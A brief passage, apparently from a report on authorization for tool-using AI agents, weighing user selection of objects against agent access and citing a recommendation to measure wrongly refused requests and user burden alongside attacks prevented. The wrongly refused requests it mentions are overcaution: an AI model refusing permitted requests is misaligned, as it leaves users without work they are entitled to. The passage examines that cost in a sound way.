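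Selection avoids some of this conflict, because Ruth might want to choose a hotel herself anyway. It helps less when the agent needs ten objects she has never heard of. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do this.
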